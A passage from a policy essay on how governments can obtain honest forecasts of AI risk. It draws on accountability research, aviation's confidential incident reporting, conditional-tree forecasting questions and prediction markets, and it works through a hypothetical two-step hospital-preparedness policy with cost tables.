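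That tendency also appears outside the laboratory. *Do the Right Thing* put staff from several advertising agencies through a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and could lead them to favour information that was socially acceptable to those they felt accountable to. A minister who wants an honest AI forecast should therefore ask for it before announcing a policy.

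The case for judging forecasters by their method alone is weaker than the early research suggested. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, by Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, pointed out blind spots in the experiments that favoured it. In a later ten-month forecasting tournament, organisers randomly assigned more than a thousand people to answer for their method, their results, both or neither. The results group was more accurate than the method group, and the gap grew over time, but the method group shared more useful knowledge with others. People who answered for both were more accurate than the method group and shared more useful knowledge than the results group.

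Those forecasters answered many questions and learned their results within months, so luck mattered less than it would for a single warning about AI. An agency could score its staff on AI questions it can settle within a year and judge their forecasts about 2032 by the reasoning alone.

### What aviation does with mistakes

On 1 December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the other airline.

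The US aviation regulator invited pilots to report their mistakes, but many were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes names before it shares what it has learned, and the regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The system has collected well over a million reports, and NASA has used them to alert airlines and the regulator to hazards. Nobody can say exactly how many crashes it has prevented, because reporting is voluntary and there is no comparable group of flights without the system.

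Staff at AI companies could send their own probability estimates to an outside body through a channel like the one pilots use for confidential safety reports. Removing names would protect staff less than it protects pilots, because only a handful of people may know about a particular test result, and mentioning it could reveal who sent the estimate.

A pilot gains nothing from nearly hitting a mountain, but a company can profit from releasing a model that it believes is dangerous. If reporting a 30% chance of disaster gave the company immunity, it could report the danger and then release the model anyway. Immunity should therefore cover employees who report dangers and forecasters who make honest mistakes, but not the company's decision to release the model.

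Lawsuits are harder to deal with. After a crash, American law bars people suing for damages from using the official investigators' report as evidence. A similar rule for forecasts would encourage companies to write them down. But it could also deprive a state such as California of its best proof that a company foresaw the harm, unless the state could still use the underlying test results.

### Questions that could change a decision

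A decision-maker has little reason to request a forecast that cannot affect any choice. Imagine a minister who thinks there is a 10% chance of an AI disaster that would do $100 million of damage. A safeguard that prevents it costs $20 million, so it is worth buying only if the chance is above 20%. Two questions might be settled before the minister must decide:

| | Chance of "yes" | Danger if "yes" | Danger if "no" |
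|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 25% | 25% | 5% |
| Question B | 50% | 11% | 9% |

The answer to B can't change the decision. If the answer to A is "yes", the minister should spend $20 million to avoid an expected loss of $25 million. Knowing the answer is therefore worth 25% of $5 million, or $1.25 million.

The Forecasting Research Institute developed a method called conditional trees for finding questions like A. Its researchers interview experts about which earlier events would most change their view of a distant outcome, then arrange those events as branches with a probability on each. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) describes a trial with 21 AI experts and a group of skilled general forecasters. The distant outcome was AI reducing the human population below 5,000 before 2100. Eight superforecasters then compared the new questions with popular AI questions from two forecasting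 sites. On average, they found the new questions that would settle by 2030 nine times as informative as the popular ones.

The panel had only eight people, and they judged how informative a question was by how much its answer would change their own forecasts, which could be wrong. Even the answers to good questions may do little to settle disagreements. In another project, the median pair of people who disagreed about AI catastrophe were 22.7 percentage points apart, and they expected one of the best questions to narrow the gap by only about 1.2 points by 2030.

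According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI*, it also runs panels of experts and skilled forecasters and makes conditional forecasts about policies. A standing panel saves a minister the trouble of recruiting forecasters for each question. But the minister has to word policy questions carefully, because governments tend to act when danger is already high. In this invented case, a pause always halves the risk:

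| | Chance of this situation | Chance the government pauses | Risk with a pause | Risk without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous | 20% | 90% | 15% | 30% |
| AI is fairly safe | 80% | 10% | 0.5% | 1% |

A forecaster who hears only that the government has paused should put the risk of disaster at 10.5%, and one who hears that it has not should put it at 1.8%. The minister should ask how a pause would change that risk if everything else stayed the same, because the gap between the two figures does not show that pauses cause disasters.

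### Markets inside and outside companies

Companies sometimes run prediction markets for their own staff. *Developer Needs and Feasible Features for AI Assistants in IDEs* (2024) describes one at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, where staff predicted which AI features developers would get. Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied markets at Google, Ford and a third company in *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015). The markets were more accurate than the companies' expert forecasts, reducing the average squared error by up to 25%, though Google's traders were too optimistic about Google.

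An internal prediction market lets junior staff express doubts without confronting a manager. Managers probably welcome a market on product features because they can easily act on the result. A price that implied a 40% chance of a dangerous capability would be less welcome, especially if a court could later demand the trading records.

Public prediction markets can produce forecasts without depending on an AI company. In 2026, Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh proposed such markets on AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews the problems these markets face. Long-term bets tie up traders' money for years, and people with a stake in AI companies might move prices to influence opinion, which is easiest when few others are trading.

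Prediction markets suit questions that will settle within a year or two, such as whether a model will pass a specified test. Suppose a contract costs 40 cents today and pays $1 in ten years if an event happens. In a savings account at 4% interest, the 40 cents would grow to 59 cents, so even a trader who puts the chance at 55% would expect to earn more by saving the money. The price can therefore stay well below the probability traders assign to the event, unless the market pays interest on their stakes. And nobody could collect on a bet that AI would wipe out humanity.

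### Protection against enforcement

People share forecasts more freely when nobody can use them against them, but a regulator can't easily use such forecasts to compel anyone. If the EU pooled companies' estimates anonymously, officials might learn that some company would probably pass the next danger tier within six months, but not which one to inspect. An employee's confidential estimate could identify the company. But if officials halted a project on that estimate alone, the company could demand to see the evidence, which might expose the employee.

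Officials can partly avoid this conflict by using protected forecasts only for inspections and inexpensive preparations. Before imposing an expensive measure on a named company or industry, they would need evidence they could show in public, such as a test result.

This hypothetical example combines the two. The danger is that anyone will be able to download a model that can break into a hospital network while a security team defends it. Parliament pays for an outside forecaster, gives it a legal right to see companies' test results, and lets the companies' staff contact it in confidence. Every three months, the forecaster publishes the probability that such a model will be available to download within a year.

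1. At 5%, an existing fund automatically gives hospitals $10 million to list their vulnerable software and rehearse emergency repairs. The preparations continue until the forecast falls below 3%.
2. If a national testing institute then finds that any company's model can do it, even one the public can't download, hospitals must carry out the full repairs, at a cost of $200 million. The health minister can delay this only by giving Parliament written reasons.

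Assume that an attack on unprepared hospitals would do $1 billion of damage, that the full repairs prevent it, and that hospitals can finish them in time only if they have rehearsed. Out of 20 warnings at 5%, about one should prove real:

| Policy | Spending over 20 warnings | Damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the warnings | $0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Full repairs after every warning | $4 billion | $0 | $4 billion |
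| Rehearse each time, repair after a positive test | $400 million | $0 | $400 million |

The two-step policy is cheapest because the 19 false alarms cost only $10 million each. The policy depends on the institute testing the right model early enough. If the institute missed half of the real dangers, the expected total cost would rise to $800 million, and if it missed more than three quarters, ignoring the warnings would be cheaper.

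A minister has more reason to want a forecast that prompts hospital rehearsals than one that could force an immediate $200 million decision. Companies have less reason to fight such a forecast, because it doesn't stop their work on its own. The rehearsals don't prevent the predicted AI model from appearing, so anyone can score the forecasts later. But hospitals would gain from exaggerated warnings, so they should have no say in the forecaster's budget or appointments.

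Companies might still withhold results, as the Treasury did with its spending pressures. A regulator could punish withholding more easily than a dishonest probability, because inspectors can find a document that a company held back. They couldn't inspect a foreign company outside the regulator's reach, so the forecaster would have to estimate that company's progress from its published models and publish a wider range.
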